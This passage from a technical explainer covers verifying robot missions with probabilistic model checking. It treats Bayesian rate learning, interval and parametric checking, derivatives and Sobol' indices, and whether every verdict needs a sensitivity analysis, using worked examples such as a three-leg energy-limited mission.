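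The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, so the unknown numbers are rates. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues learn them with Bayesian methods, which combine a prior (a belief held before seeing the data) with observations to produce a posterior. They use one method for events the robot encounters regularly and another for events that happen once or never.

Failed cleaning attempts are regular events. Let $\lambda_0$ be the expert's estimate of the rate, and let $t_0$ be the weight it deserves, expressed as the length of observation that would be equally convincing. After $n$ events in time $t$, the new estimate is

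$$\lambda = \frac{t_0\lambda_0+n}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t_0$ is small, the data soon outweighs $\lambda_0$. Experts may disagree about both values, so the method accepts a range for each and computes the lowest and highest results.

Suppose the prior rate lies between 0.0163 and 0.0179, close to the values in the study, with a weight of 10 to 20 time units. If the robot then fails once in 10 time units, the range for the rate becomes 0.044 to 0.059. The failure raises the estimate and makes the range about nine times wider, because the result now depends heavily on the prior's weight. Statisticians call this prior-data conflict.

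Catastrophic damage is an event that the robot should never see. The expert doesn't need to supply a full probability distribution, only statements such as "I am 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.001 per hour". Many distributions fit such a statement. The method computes the estimate for the most favourable and the least favourable of them, given that nothing has happened in $t$ hours. If the expert has confidence $\theta$ that the rate is at most $\varepsilon$, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is

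$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\cdot\frac{e^{\varepsilon t-1}}{t}\quad\text{for } t<\frac{1}{\varepsilon}, \qquad \frac{\varepsilon}{\theta}\quad\text{after that.}$$

| Hours without damage | Upper limit for the damage rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 100 | 0.0015 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.0011 |

At first, the upper limit is well above 0.001 because there is a 10% chance that the expert is wrong. It falls quickly and then stops falling. Even a million hours without damage would not bring it below 0.001, because the expert's statement also fits a robot whose rate is exactly 0.001.

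The same method estimates how quickly the robot can clean each chain, because the robot can succeed on a given chain at most once. For both kinds of singular event, the study uses statements at two levels instead of one.

### Three attempts at the third chain

Before each cleaning attempt, the robot checks its possible plans for the remaining chains. A plan must keep the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and the expected energy use within what the robot has left. Of the plans that meet both requirements, the robot picks the one that cleans the most chains, breaking ties at random. Because the results are ranges, the unfavourable end of a range can rule a plan out.

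At the third chain, the robot has eight plans that include cleaning it:

| Attempt | Plans that meet the requirements | Plan chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 8 | 1 | Cleaning fails |
| Second | 2 to 8 | 3, in a tie with 2 and 5 | Cleaning fails |
| Third | 4 to 8 | 5 | Chain cleaned |

Plan 1 cleans all four remaining chains. Judging from the ties, plans 2, 3 and 5 each leave out one of the later chains. By the third attempt, plans 2 and 3 need too much energy but plan 5 does not, presumably because it leaves out the chain that takes the most energy to clean. Each failed attempt at this chain therefore uses energy that the robot would otherwise have spent on later ones.

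In another case in the study's supplement, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues follow repeated failures to clean one chain. The ranges for damage and energy both widen with every attempt. The first three attempts satisfy the damage requirement, but before the fourth no plan meets both requirements, so the robot skips the chain. More observations usually narrow a range, but here each failure is evidence that the chain cannot be cleaned quickly, and a slower job uses more energy and gives damage more time to occur.

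Skipping the chain is safe, but the operator then has to send another robot or a human team. Whether this caution was worthwhile depends on the true rates. All of the reported missions took place in simulation, where these rates are available, so it would be useful to compare the decisions with those of a robot that knew them.

The amount of computation doubles with each remaining chain. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues report 64 plans to analyse at the first chain and 32 at the second. These numbers would halve if they left out plans that skip the current chain, as they do at chain 3. Over ten runs, the time per decision varied little, and nearly all of it went on model checking rather than on learning the rates. They consider the time reasonable for this mission. But 16 chains would give 65,536 plans, so a longer mission would need a search that doesn't check every plan.

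### Doing the hard calculation before launch

An earlier framework does most of its computing before the mission. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) models an underwater robot that searches for a valve panel and turns its valves. Before launch, PRISM derives a formula for each property, with the unknown probabilities as variables, much like $1-3q^2+2q^3$ for the three-leg mission. During the mission, the robot only has to insert the latest ranges for those probabilities into the formulas.

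The researchers simulated 49 past missions, using parameter values that drew on a European underwater robotics project. While searching at one of its two speeds, the robot made 1,566 transitions, and 85 of them found the panel. The prior put the probability between 0.01 and 0.1, with the weight of 100 to 300 observations. The limits of the new range are

$$\frac{300\times0.01+85}{300+1566}=0.047 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{300\times0.1+85}{300+1566}=0.062.$$

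The true value in the simulation was 0.05. With all the updated ranges, the next mission had a success probability between 0.857 and 0.961 and a probability of catastrophic failure between 0.0008 and 0.0016. A requirement of 0.9 for success would therefore have remained undecided before launch.

During the fiftieth mission, the ranges for success and catastrophic failure widened over roughly the first 100 steps, partly because the robot had not found the panel. It found the panel on step 101, and the ranges narrowed. Zhao, Robu and colleagues suggest using such widening as an alarm. In a large area of muddy water, one range might keep growing. If a sensor failed to detect the mud, several ranges would start to grow at the same time, because the robot's actual state would differ from its estimated state.

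### Working backwards from the whole robot

An expert may not know how often a robot's arm fails but know from experience how often the whole job succeeds. EPIK, a tool that Gerasimou and Zhao (2026) present in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, uses such knowledge of the whole job. One of their examples is a fruit-picking robot that moves into position, tries to pick a fruit, and after a failure either tries again or gives up. Experts know from 200 earlier missions that the robot succeeds with probability 0.8 and takes 4.75 seconds on average, but nobody has recorded its energy use.

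Let $x$ be the probability that picking fails and $y$ the probability that the robot then tries again. Positioning works with probability 0.9. Positioning, picking and deciding take 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and each uses 1 unit of energy. Then

$$\text{success}=\frac{0.9(1-x)}{1-0.9xy},\quad \text{time}=\frac{2.8+2.7x}{1-0.9xy},\quad \text{energy}=\frac{1.9+0.9x}{1-0.9xy}.$$

(The paper prints the last two as products, evidently because division signs are missing.) The two known averages give $x=0.316$ and $y=0.811$, so the robot uses 2.84 units of energy per fruit, though nobody has measured this figure.

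EPIK works with probability distributions instead of single averages. An evolutionary algorithm, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations, searches for parameter distributions that reproduce the experts' knowledge. The tool then computes the unobserved property from them. In a test with one unknown parameter, the resulting averages were within 0.004 of the correct values. With two or three unknowns, the match to the experts' knowledge was still close but less precise. Two of the three evolutionary algorithms performed about equally well and clearly better than the third.

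With three unknowns and two known averages, many combinations fit, but they may all give nearly the same final answer. If the probability of successful positioning is also unknown, the averages of 0.8 and 4.75 seconds are consistent with the robot retrying after anywhere from 49% to 100% of its failed picks. Yet every combination that fits gives an energy use between 2.77 and 2.88 units.

The match became worse as the experts' information conflicted more, so a poor match can be a sign that the user should consult them again. Deriving the formulas took between a few seconds and about eight minutes, after which each evaluation took milliseconds. Gerasimou and Zhao stress that the result for the unobserved property is sound only if the experts are right and the model has the correct structure. For instance, if a robot used far more energy on a second attempt than on a first, the figure of 2.84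 units would be wrong even though both known averages would stay the same.

### Priors are choices too

A critic can object that Bayesian methods replace one guess with another. In the mooring-chain study, the prior puts about 88% confidence in a damage rate below $10^{-8}$ and 98% in one below $10^{-7}$. After 100 time units without damage, the study's formula gives an upper limit of about $8\times10^{-5}$, hundreds of times higher than even the higher of these rates. Almost all of that limit comes from the 2% left for rates of $10^{-7}$ or more. Changing 98% to 99% would therefore roughly halve the limit, and an expert would probably struggle to justify one figure over the other.

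Without a prior, showing that an event is very rare takes an impractical amount of data. If a robot completes $n$ operations without damage, the data alone shows with 95% confidence only that the probability of damage per operation is below about $3/n$. Showing that it is below one in a million would take about three million operations without damage. Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues reply that their method needs much less than a complete prior, and that engineers often have the partial knowledge it requires, for example from safety standards that classify components by their failure probability. They acknowledge that even a partial prior can be hard to establish.

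Another difficulty, for regular events, is that the ranges reflect doubt about the prior but not chance variation in the data. Suppose the engineer with 10 high-energy legs in 50 starts from a prior of 0.1 to 0.3, with the weight of 1 to 5 observations. The method puts the probability of a high-energy leg at 0.191 to 0.209, which gives a mission success probability of 0.887 to 0.905. The confidence interval from the same logs gave a success probability of 0.74 to 0.96.

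In the valve-turning study, one of the unknown probabilities was 0.001 in the simulation, but the range after 49 missions was 0.0014 to 0.0032, which excludes the true value. A reader could easily assume that such a range almost certainly contains the true value, so it would be safer to report a confidence interval, or its Bayesian equivalent, alongside it.

Badings (2025) develops verification techniques that work from samples of the uncertain parameters and assume nothing about the shape of their distribution. The engineer still needs samples that represent the real robot's conditions.

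### When the range is too wide to decide

The opposite complaint is that intervals wide enough to reflect the uncertainty may be too wide to be useful. Suppose a model has 20 uncertain probabilities, and each one's interval has an independent 95% chance of containing the true value. The chance that all 20 intervals do so is only 36%. Raising that to 95% requires about 99.7% for each interval, so every interval must be wider. The checker then assumes that all 20 probabilities sit at the worst ends of their intervals at once, which is unlikely.

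Part of this width is avoidable. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, describe the statistics in leading tools that learn a model from samples as "quite naive". Another cause is that the usual methods estimate each transition separately even when several depend on the same quantity. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, learn the shared quantity instead and report substantially tighter ranges.

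Suppose the engineer has logs of 50 runs of the three-leg mission, and each leg was expensive in 10 of them. Estimating each leg separately gives a probability of 0.11 to 0.33 that it is expensive, and a mission success probability of 0.74 to 0.96. If the three legs share one probability, the engineer can combine the logs into 30 expensive legs in 150. The range for success then narrows to 0.82 to 0.94, so the mission meets a requirement of 0.8, which the wider range left undecided.

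If the range still includes the required bound, the engineer can give the robot a larger battery or collect more data, ideally on the parameter that matters most in a sensitivity analysis. With 5 units of energy, the success probability is between 0.96 and 0.999 even with data from only the original 50 legs, so the robot meets a requirement of 0.95.

Combining the logs can also mislead if the three legs have different probabilities, for example because the last leg is usually into the wind. The combined interval is then a precise estimate of an average that describes none of the legs. The logs above show no difference, with 10 high-energy legs in each position, but 50 missions are too few to rule out a moderate one.

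## How is the sensitivity of a verdict measured?

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when the model's parameters or structural choices change. In the three-leg mission with 4 units of energy, the main parameter is $q$, the probability that a leg uses a lot of energy. The engineer estimates $q$ at 0.2.

### Sweeping one parameter

The engineer can change $q$ in steps, keep everything else fixed and run the checker each time. PRISM automates this with a feature called experiments, which Abeywickrama and colleagues used to plot results for their cloakroom robots.

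| $q$ | Success with 4 units | Success with 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.972 | 0.999 |
| 0.15 | 0.939 | 0.997 |
| 0.20 | 0.896 | 0.992 |
| 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.984 |
| 0.30 | 0.784 | 0.973 |

With 5 units, the mission meets a requirement of 0.95 at every value in the table. With 4 units, the verdict on a requirement of 0.9 changes at a value somewhere between 0.15 and 0.2.

A sweep also works for numbers that aren't probabilities, such as the charge below which the nuclear inspection robot of Abeywickrama and colleagues aborts its mission. Raising this threshold from 0 to 40 has no effect on success, because the charge never falls below 40 while the mission is unfinished. A sweep therefore shows that the threshold matters only if it goes past 40. At 41, the robot aborts after three full-speed moves, so it can finish only if a radiation warning slows it during the first two moves, which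 happens in at most about 15% of missions.

Each parameter added to a joint sweep multiplies the number of runs. Sweeping five parameters with ten values each takes 100,000 runs, or more than 11 days at ten seconds per run.

### A formula instead of a number

Parametric model checking returns a formula, like those PRISM derived for the valve-turning robot. The usual method is state elimination, which removes intermediate states one at a time and replaces the paths through them with direct transitions.

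In the three-leg mission, removing the two states after the first leg leaves these possibilities. The robot has one leg and 2 units left with probability $(1-q)^2$, and is then certain to finish. It has one leg and 1 unit left with probability $2q(1-q)$, and then needs a cheap leg. The probability of success is therefore the earlier $1-3q^2+2q^3$, here in factored form:

$$(1-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)(1-q) = (1-q)^2(1+2q).$$

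If a state has a loop back to itself, the checker divides the state's other transition probabilities by the probability of leaving. If the docking robot docks with probability $a$ and crashes with probability $c$ at each attempt, this gives a probability of $a/(a+c)$ that it eventually docks, without value iteration.

*Accelerated Model Checking of Parametric Markov Chains* (Gainer, Hahn and Schewe, 2018) gives the example of simulating a die by tossing a biased coin. If heads has probability $x$, one face of the die comes up with probability $(1-x)^2/(2-x)$, which is 1/6 for a fair coin.

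Formulas for real models can be very large. Winkler, Junges and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* that the formula is a polynomial if the chain has no loops and otherwise a ratio of polynomials, and that the number of terms can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. Gainer and colleagues store the formula as a network of additions and multiplications in which repeated parts appear only once, which often made their analysis 20 to 120 times faster. The networks can have millions of nodes, too many for a person to read, but a computer can still evaluate them quickly for a plot or a sweep.

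PRISM and Storm both support parametric checking. According to *QANAD* (2024), PRISM's version for Markov chains covers the probability of eventually reaching a goal, expected rewards and long-run behaviour. The paper does not list queries with a deadline.

A more serious limitation for missions with limited energy is that the symbols can stand only for probabilities or rewards. Battery capacity, the energy used on a leg and the reserve threshold determine which states and transitions exist, and Gainer and colleagues deliberately leave out parameters that change a model's size or shape. The robot with 5 units of energy therefore needs a new analysis, which gives $1-q^3$.

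When an exact formula would take too long to compute, Chi, Liu and colleagues run the checker at randomly chosen parameter values and fit a polynomial to the results (*PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models*, 2026). The method guarantees, with a chosen confidence, that the polynomial's error stays within a known margin for all but a small share of the parameter range. If that share is 5% and the confidence is 99%, a standard bound requires 385 runs to fit a cubic polynomial in one parameter and 2,865 to fit a quadratic in ten parameters. Because the guarantee leaves out up to 5% of the range, a failure confined to 2% of it could still go undetected.

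### Derivatives

The derivative of the three-leg formula with respect to $q$ is $-6q(1-q)$, or $-0.96$ at $q=0.2$. If $q$ is really 0.21, the success probability is about 0.01 lower. With 5 units of energy, the derivative is $-3q^2$, or $-0.12$ at the same $q$, so a small error in $q$ changes the success probability only an eighth as much.

*Polar* (2026) describes a tool that derives formulas for expected values in probabilistic loops and differentiates them automatically. But a checker can also compute derivatives without a formula. Suppose the docking robot succeeds with probability 0.3 at each attempt and crashes with probability $c$. Its chance $x$ of docking in the end satisfies

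$$x = 0.3 + (0.7-c)\,x.$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $c$ gives

$$x' = -x + (0.7-c)\,x'.$$

With $c=0.1$, the first equation gives $x=0.75$. The second then becomes $0.4\,x'=-0.75$, so $x'$ is $-1.875$.

A larger model has one such equation per state. If $P$ is the table of transition probabilities, $r$ the reward in each state and $x$ the expected total reward from each state, then

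$$(I-P)\,x = r, \qquad (I-P)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial v}\,x$$

for each parameter $v$ in the transition probabilities, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023) use these equations in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*, and extend the method to models with ranges for their probabilities. A model with 100 parameters needs one system of equations for the result and 100 more for the derivatives, all with the same left-hand side.

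### Where should the delivery vehicle collect data?

In the main example, a ground vehicle follows a fixed route over a grid to collect a package and deliver it to a warehouse. The grid has five types of terrain. On each, the vehicle may slip and stay where it is, with a probability that the engineer estimates from samples. The mission takes 25.51 steps on average with these estimates and 21.62 with the true probabilities.

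| Terrain | True slip probability | Estimate | Samples | Derivative of expected time | Change in worst-case time per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 12 | 16.00 | −2.74 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 36 | 2.93 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 60 | 22.96 | −0.07 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 22 | 8.59 | −0.16 |

A vehicle that slips with probability $v$ needs $1/(1-v)$ steps per move on average. The published figures fit a route with four moves on terrain 1, one on terrain 2, five on terrain 4 and three on terrain 5, so the expected time is

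$$\frac{4}{1-v_1}+\frac{1}{1-v_2}+\frac{5}{1-v_4}+\frac{3}{1-v_5}.$$

Terrain 4 has the largest derivative because the vehicle makes the most moves there and slips often. Terrain 3 has a derivative of zero because the vehicle never crosses it.

However, most of the error comes from terrain 1. Replacing its estimate with the true value removes 2.67 of the 3.89 extra steps, while doing the same for terrain 4 removes only 0.71. The engineer doesn't know the true values but does know that terrain 1 has only 12 samples.

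Badings and colleagues therefore give each slip probability a range that depends on its number of samples. They compute the longest expected time the ranges allow, then differentiate it with respect to the number of samples. A standard formula for 90% intervals (Hoeffding's inequality) reproduces the published values:

| | Terrain 1 | Terrain 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Upper end of the range for the slip probability | 0.85 | 0.69 |
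| Derivative of expected time at that end | 186 | 52 |
| Drop in the upper end from one more sample | 0.0147 | 0.0013 |
| Drop in worst-case time (steps) | 2.74 | 0.07 |

An extra sample narrows the range for terrain 1 much more than for terrain 4. The worst case is also more sensitive to terrain 1, because at a slip probability of 0.85 the vehicle needs almost seven steps per move. An engineer who relied on the ordinary derivatives, taken at the estimates, would have sampled terrain 4 instead.

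The figure of −2.74 applies only to the next sample. If the estimate stays at 0.5, 12 more samples on terrain 1 would reduce the worst-case time by about 11 steps, rather than the 33 obtained by multiplying 2.74 by 12. The engineer therefore has to recompute the derivatives as data comes in. Badings and colleagues tested choosing each batch of samples by the largest derivative, using a grid with 100 terrain types and a drone model with 1,053 parameters. This brought the worst-case result towards the true value faster than three other strategies, including uniform sampling and sampling wherever the range was widest.

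### How derivatives scale

The method can handle large models. On a grid with 1.28 million states and 1,000 parameters, computing the result took 15 minutes. Finding the largest derivative took 26 minutes with an optimisation that identifies the most influential parameters without computing every derivative. Computing all 1,000 would have taken about ten hours.

For ordinary Markov chains, a derivative is also the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits to the state times the parameter's effect on one visit. The vehicle spends 10.7 steps on terrain 4 on average, and each slip there adds 2.14 steps, which gives the 22.96 in the table. The expected visits are the same for every parameter, so solving one extra system of equations could give all 1,000 derivatives.

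For models with ranges, computing the robust result takes most of the time. With 20,000 states and 1,000 parameters, this took 340 seconds, and finding the largest derivative took another 3.5 seconds. With 80,000 states, the solver had not found the robust result after an hour. The 2023 method also doesn't cover models with open choices.

In models with ranges, the derivative doesn't always exist. In the earlier example of a leg that may use little energy, use a lot or end in a fault, the high-energy outcome had a probability of 0.25 in the worst case. Suppose 0.25 were also the upper limit for that outcome. Raising the limit would change nothing, but lowering it would shift probability to the low-energy outcome and improve the result. The slope therefore differs on either side of 0.25. Badings and colleagues' equations detect such cases.

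*Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains* (Gall, Hasuo and Seiller, 2026) estimates derivatives by simulation, without building the full list of states. For the three-leg mission, a successful run would gain $1/q$, or 5, for every high-energy leg and lose $1/(1-q)$, or 1.25, for every low-energy one, while a failed run would score zero. A run has probability 0.512 of succeeding with a score of −3.75 and probability 0.384 of succeeding with a score of 2.5. The expected score is therefore $-1.92+0.96=-0.96$, which is the exact derivative.

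Estimating the derivative by simulation introduces sampling error. With 100,000 runs, the estimate for the three-leg mission would usually be within 0.02 of the true derivative. On artificial models with 100 parameters and up to about 260,000 states, Gall and colleagues' estimates from a million runs had a relative error of about 1.3%. Their method was much faster than an exact solver, which needed more than 200 seconds on the largest models. Like any simulation, it can miss rare failures.

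### How far is the verdict from flipping?

A derivative measures how quickly the result changes but ignores the required bound. For a pass or fail verdict, the engineer also needs the distance to the flip, which is how far a parameter can move before the verdict changes. In the three-leg mission, setting $(1-q)^2(1+2q)$ equal to the bound gives the value of $q$ where this happens:

| Required success | Verdict at $q=0.2$ | Verdict flips at | Expensive legs out of 50 that would flip it |
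|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | pass | 0.244 | 13 or more |
| 0.90 | fail | 0.196 | 9 or fewer |
| 0.95 | fail | 0.135 | 6 or fewer |

The estimate of 0.2 came from 10 high-energy legs in 50. If there had been one fewer high-energy leg, the mission would have met the requirement of 0.9. The derivative is the same in all three rows, but a much smaller change in the estimate would reverse the second verdict than either of the others.

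When several parameters are uncertain, the change needed to reverse the verdict depends on which of them change. If each leg has its own probability of high energy use, lowering all three by 0.0042 is enough to meet the 0.9 requirement. If only the first leg's probability changes, it has to fall by 0.0125. Perturbation analysis, which Badings and colleagues discuss as related work, is used to find the largest combined change that keeps the result within given limits. When several states share parameters, finding it is as hard as checking every combination of values in a region.

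### A failure in the middle of the range

For the three-leg mission, testing the two ends of a range for $q$ is enough, because the probability of success always falls as $q$ rises. Testing the ends is not enough for the earlier flight east and back west, because its success probability is 0.79 when the chance of an easterly wind is 0.3 or 0.7, but only 0.75 when it is 0.5. The flight therefore meets a requirement of 0.77 at both ends of the range but not in the middle.

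It is hard to know in advance whether checking only the ends of a parameter's range is enough. According to *Analyzing Value Functions of States in Parametric Markov Chains* (2025), deciding whether a result only rises or only falls as a parameter increases is coNP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. *Verification of Parametric Markov Automata under Time-bounded Reachability* (2026) relies on extra assumptions to ensure that the highest and lowest results occur at the corners of a parameter region.

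Parameter lifting checks a whole region of parameter values. Heck, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) improve the method in *Generalized Parameter Lifting*. In one of their examples, the probability of reaching a state is $p(1-p)q$, and it must stay below 20% for every $p$ between 0.3 and 0.6 and every $q$ between 0.6 and 0.7. The true maximum is 17.5%, at $p=0.5$ and $q=0.7$. An interval model treats the two uses of $p$ as independent and gives a maximum of 29.4%, so it can't confirm the requirement.

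The algorithm then splits the region. For $p$ between 0.3 and 0.4, the interval model gives 19.6%, which is low enough. For the rest it gives 25.2%, so the algorithm splits that part again and needs at least six checks in total. Heck and colleagues reduce this to one by first merging the transitions that share $p$. With this step, their program takes seconds to analyse some models with up to 100 parameters that the older version could not analyse.

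An engineer can also search directly for the worst value. Chi and colleagues use an algorithm that repeatedly divides the parameter range into smaller boxes and concentrates on those that seem likely to contain it. The search can find a failure, but if it finds none, the engineer can't rule one out without further assumptions about how sharply the result can change as the parameters vary.

Steep changes are a problem for sampling in general. In another of Heck and colleagues' examples, the probability of success is $p$ for every $p$ below 1 but drops to 0 when $p$ is exactly 1. The wind-farm drone's dip between 12 and 13 Ah poses a similar problem. Success is certain at 11 Ah and unaffected by small changes in capacity, so results near 11 Ah don't reveal the failures at larger capacities.

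### Changing several parameters at once

Some effects appear only when two parameters change together. Suppose two chargers are out of order independently, with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and a robot gets stuck only if both are out of order. The robot then gets stuck with probability $ab$. If the model starts with $a$ and $b$ at 0, varying either one alone has no effect on this probability.

Global sensitivity analysis covers the whole range of every parameter instead of one starting point. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes three families of methods: quick screening, measures based on variance, and measures calculated on a substitute for the model that needs less computation.

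Variance-based measures, known as Sobol' indices, treat the parameters as random and divide the variance of the result among them. As *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) explains, a parameter's first-order index is the average share of the variance that disappears when its value is fixed. Its total index also includes its interactions with other parameters. If $a$ and $b$ are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, both have a first-order index of 3/7 and a total index of 4/7. The remaining 1/7 of the variance comes from their interaction.

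The three-leg mission also has a second uncertain quantity, the probability $w$ that the wind carries over from one leg to the next. With 4 units, the success probability is

$$(1-q)\left(1+(1-w)^2\,q(1-2q)\right).$$

Suppose $w$ may be anywhere from 0 to 1. The shares then depend on how well the engineer knows $q$:

| Range for $q$ | Share of variance due to $q$ | Share due to $w$ |
|---|---|---|
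| 0.10 to 0.30 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.17 to 0.24 | 33% | 67% |

With little data on $q$, the engineer should record more legs. Once about 500 recorded legs have narrowed the range to the one in the second row, it is more useful to study how long the wind lasts. Hart and Gremaud (2018) warn about this dependence in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*. They note that the user has to choose a distribution for each input, and that the indices are useful only if they change little under a different choice.

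Researchers have applied Sobol' indices to Markov models in biology, for example to simulated epidemics in *Performing global sensitivity analysis on simulations of a continuous-time Markov chain model* (2022). Chance affects each simulation, so the analysis has to separate the effect of chance from that of the parameters. A probabilistic model checker makes the analysis easier because its result for given parameter values has no sampling error.

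The indices explain variation in the computed probability but don't show whether the verdict changes. If the requirement for the three-leg mission were 0.6, every combination of values in the table would meet it, but the shares of the variation would be the same.

Chi, Turrini and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the sensitivity of a verdict in *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs*. They draw all parameters at random and estimate how many draws an engineer needs to find the requirements that can fail. If a requirement fails in a share $m$ of the parameter space, all $k$ draws miss it with probability $(1-m)^k$. For three requirements that fail in 20%, 5% and 2% of the space, an average of 0.14 requirements remain undiscovered after 100 draws, and 0.02 after 200. The shares depend on the distribution from which the parameters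 are drawn, which was uniform in the experiments.

### Changing the structure and running the check again

To test a structural choice, the engineer builds a second version of the model and compares the results. For the three-leg mission with 4 units, the structure affects both the success probability and its sensitivity to $q$:

| Structure | Success at $q=0.2$ | Derivative | Meets a requirement of 0.85 up to |
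|---|---|---|---|
| Independent legs | 0.896 | −0.96 | $q=0.244$ |
| Wind carries over half the time | 0.824 | −0.99 | $q=0.173$ |
| One wind throughout | 0.8 | −1 | $q=0.15$ |
| Independent legs, two-well battery, no rest | 0 | 0 | never |

The first three derivatives are almost equal, although the first version passes and the next two fail. Knowing how strongly the result depends on $q$ therefore doesn't help predict the effect of lasting wind.

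Changing one structural choice at a time can also mislead. With 5 units, the results for two choices are:

| | Independent legs | One wind throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Single-store battery | 0.992 | 0.8 |
| Two-well battery, no rest | 0.512 | 0.8 |

Compared with the top-left case, lasting wind lowers success by 0.192 and the two-well battery lowers it by 0.48. Success with both changes is 0.8, whereas adding the two effects would give 0.32. With the two-well battery, the robot needs three low-energy legs in a row, which are more likely when the wind lasts.

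The number of versions doubles with every yes-or-no choice, so ten choices give 1,024 models. Heck and colleagues combine such versions into one model by representing each choice as a parameter that is either 0 or 1. Their algorithm checks all versions together, along with ranges for the ordinary parameters. Earlier forms of parameter lifting couldn't do this because setting a probability to 0 removes a transition and changes the model's structure.

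Someone still has to think of each alternative model and write it down. In the single-store model, setting $q$ to 0 makes every leg low-energy, and a robot with 4 units always finishes. A robot with the two-well battery fails on the same three low-energy legs, and no value of $q$ in the single-store model produces this failure. An engineer would think of the two-well model only after learning about the recovery effect or noticing a real robot stop before its battery was empty.

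## Should every verdict come with a sensitivity analysis?

The argument for always adding one runs as follows:

1. A verdict holds only for the model behind it.
2. Most missions have several defensible models.
3. Missions with limited energy contain thresholds, where a small change in the model can reverse the outcome.
4. So anyone who approves a mission on a single verdict may be relying on a choice that another competent engineer would have made differently.

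Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* that anyone who turns to any kind of model for insight should demand an analysis in which everything uncertain varies at the same time.

By definition, a verdict holds only for its model, but one model can cover many cases. For example, a verdict from an interval model holds for every probability within the model's ranges.

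Whether several models are defensible depends on the data. The wind-farm study had sources for two fade rates, one ten times the other. Modellers also have to choose a language for describing the mission. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) compare four such languages, find no widely accepted standard, and conclude that the choice is not neutral. But an operator with logs of thousands of trips by the same robot in the same building can rule out most alternatives.

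In the nuclear inspection model of Abeywickrama and colleagues, a small change in energy use can sharply change the result. If each full-speed move used 23% of the battery instead of 20%, the robot would have 31% left before its last move, just above the abort limit of 30%, and could finish. At 24%, it would have 28% left and abort. By a hand calculation from the published code, going from 23% to 24% lowers the probability of success from 0.93 to 0.07. The change is this abrupt because each move uses a fixed amount of energy. In the three-leg mission, where energy use is random, the result changes gradually with the probability of a high-energy leg.

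A verdict doesn't need a full sensitivity analysis if the mission is far from any threshold. But an engineer can't tell from the verdict alone how far away the thresholds are, so nearly every mission needs some check, even if it takes only a line of arithmetic.

### Is a pessimistic model enough?

An engineer could instead choose a cautious value for every parameter and check the mission once. If it passes, it should also pass with less cautious values.

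Choosing a cautious value for an uncertain parameter works when the engineer knows which direction is cautious. In the wind-farm mission, neither a larger nor a smaller battery capacity is always the cautious assumption, because a smaller battery is sometimes safer. Lasting wind makes a three-leg mission riskier for a robot with 4 units of energy but safer for one with 3.

Pessimistic estimates also compound. If the energy for a flight is the product of five quantities and the engineer sets each 10% too high, the result is 61% too high. The Nuclear Institute's *Appropriate conservatism in safety cases* warns that combining cautious inputs can easily give a "ridiculously unrealistic" output without the analyst knowing. It recommends explicitly listing the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions as well as doing sensitivity analysis.

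A pessimistic model is therefore a good first test. If it is clear which way to adjust each assumption to be cautious, a mission that passes may need no further analysis. A failure may only mean that the assumptions were too harsh.

### Computing time and the choice of ranges

Measuring how a result responds to each of $p$ parameters takes between $p+1$ and $2p$ runs, according to *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*. In *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*, Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) report that PRISM needs about 40 seconds to check one property of the mail delivery robot. At that speed, analysing ten parameters would take 7 to 13 minutes of computing. By comparison, an engineer spends 5 to 10 minutes just putting one requirement into the structured form their method needs.

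Varying everything together takes longer. A thousand runs of the mail robot's model would take about 11 hours, so they could be done overnight. A thousand runs of the Glasgow drone model, which has 116 million states, would take three to ten days. Computing time is therefore a valid objection for the largest models and for robots that must recheck their plans within seconds.

Changing only one parameter at a time saves time but misses the combined effects of changing several. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies*, found a strong overreliance on this method in another field, the valuation of investments that a company can delay or change.

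A critic may also object that the ranges are arbitrary. In the 2020 manifesto, Saltelli and colleagues criticise a prediction of up to 190,000 COVID-19 deaths in Africa for this reason. The scenario behind it raised ten probabilities by 10% each, with no evidence that they were equally uncertain.

An engineer can report the parameter value at which the verdict changes without choosing a range for that parameter. The nuclear robot's result no longer holds when a full-speed move uses more than 23.3% of the battery, which is 17% above the modelled figure. Someone who has driven the robot over a rough floor can judge whether that energy use is plausible. Where an analysis does need ranges, *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) sensibly recommends, for a similar kind of study, giving a short reason for each one, even if it only explains an educated guess.

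### When the answer is "undecided"

Realistic ranges of assumptions may be so wide that the mission passes under some and fails under others. The economist Edward Leamer considers a conclusion sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the range of results is narrow enough to be useful. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012) quote this test with approval in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*

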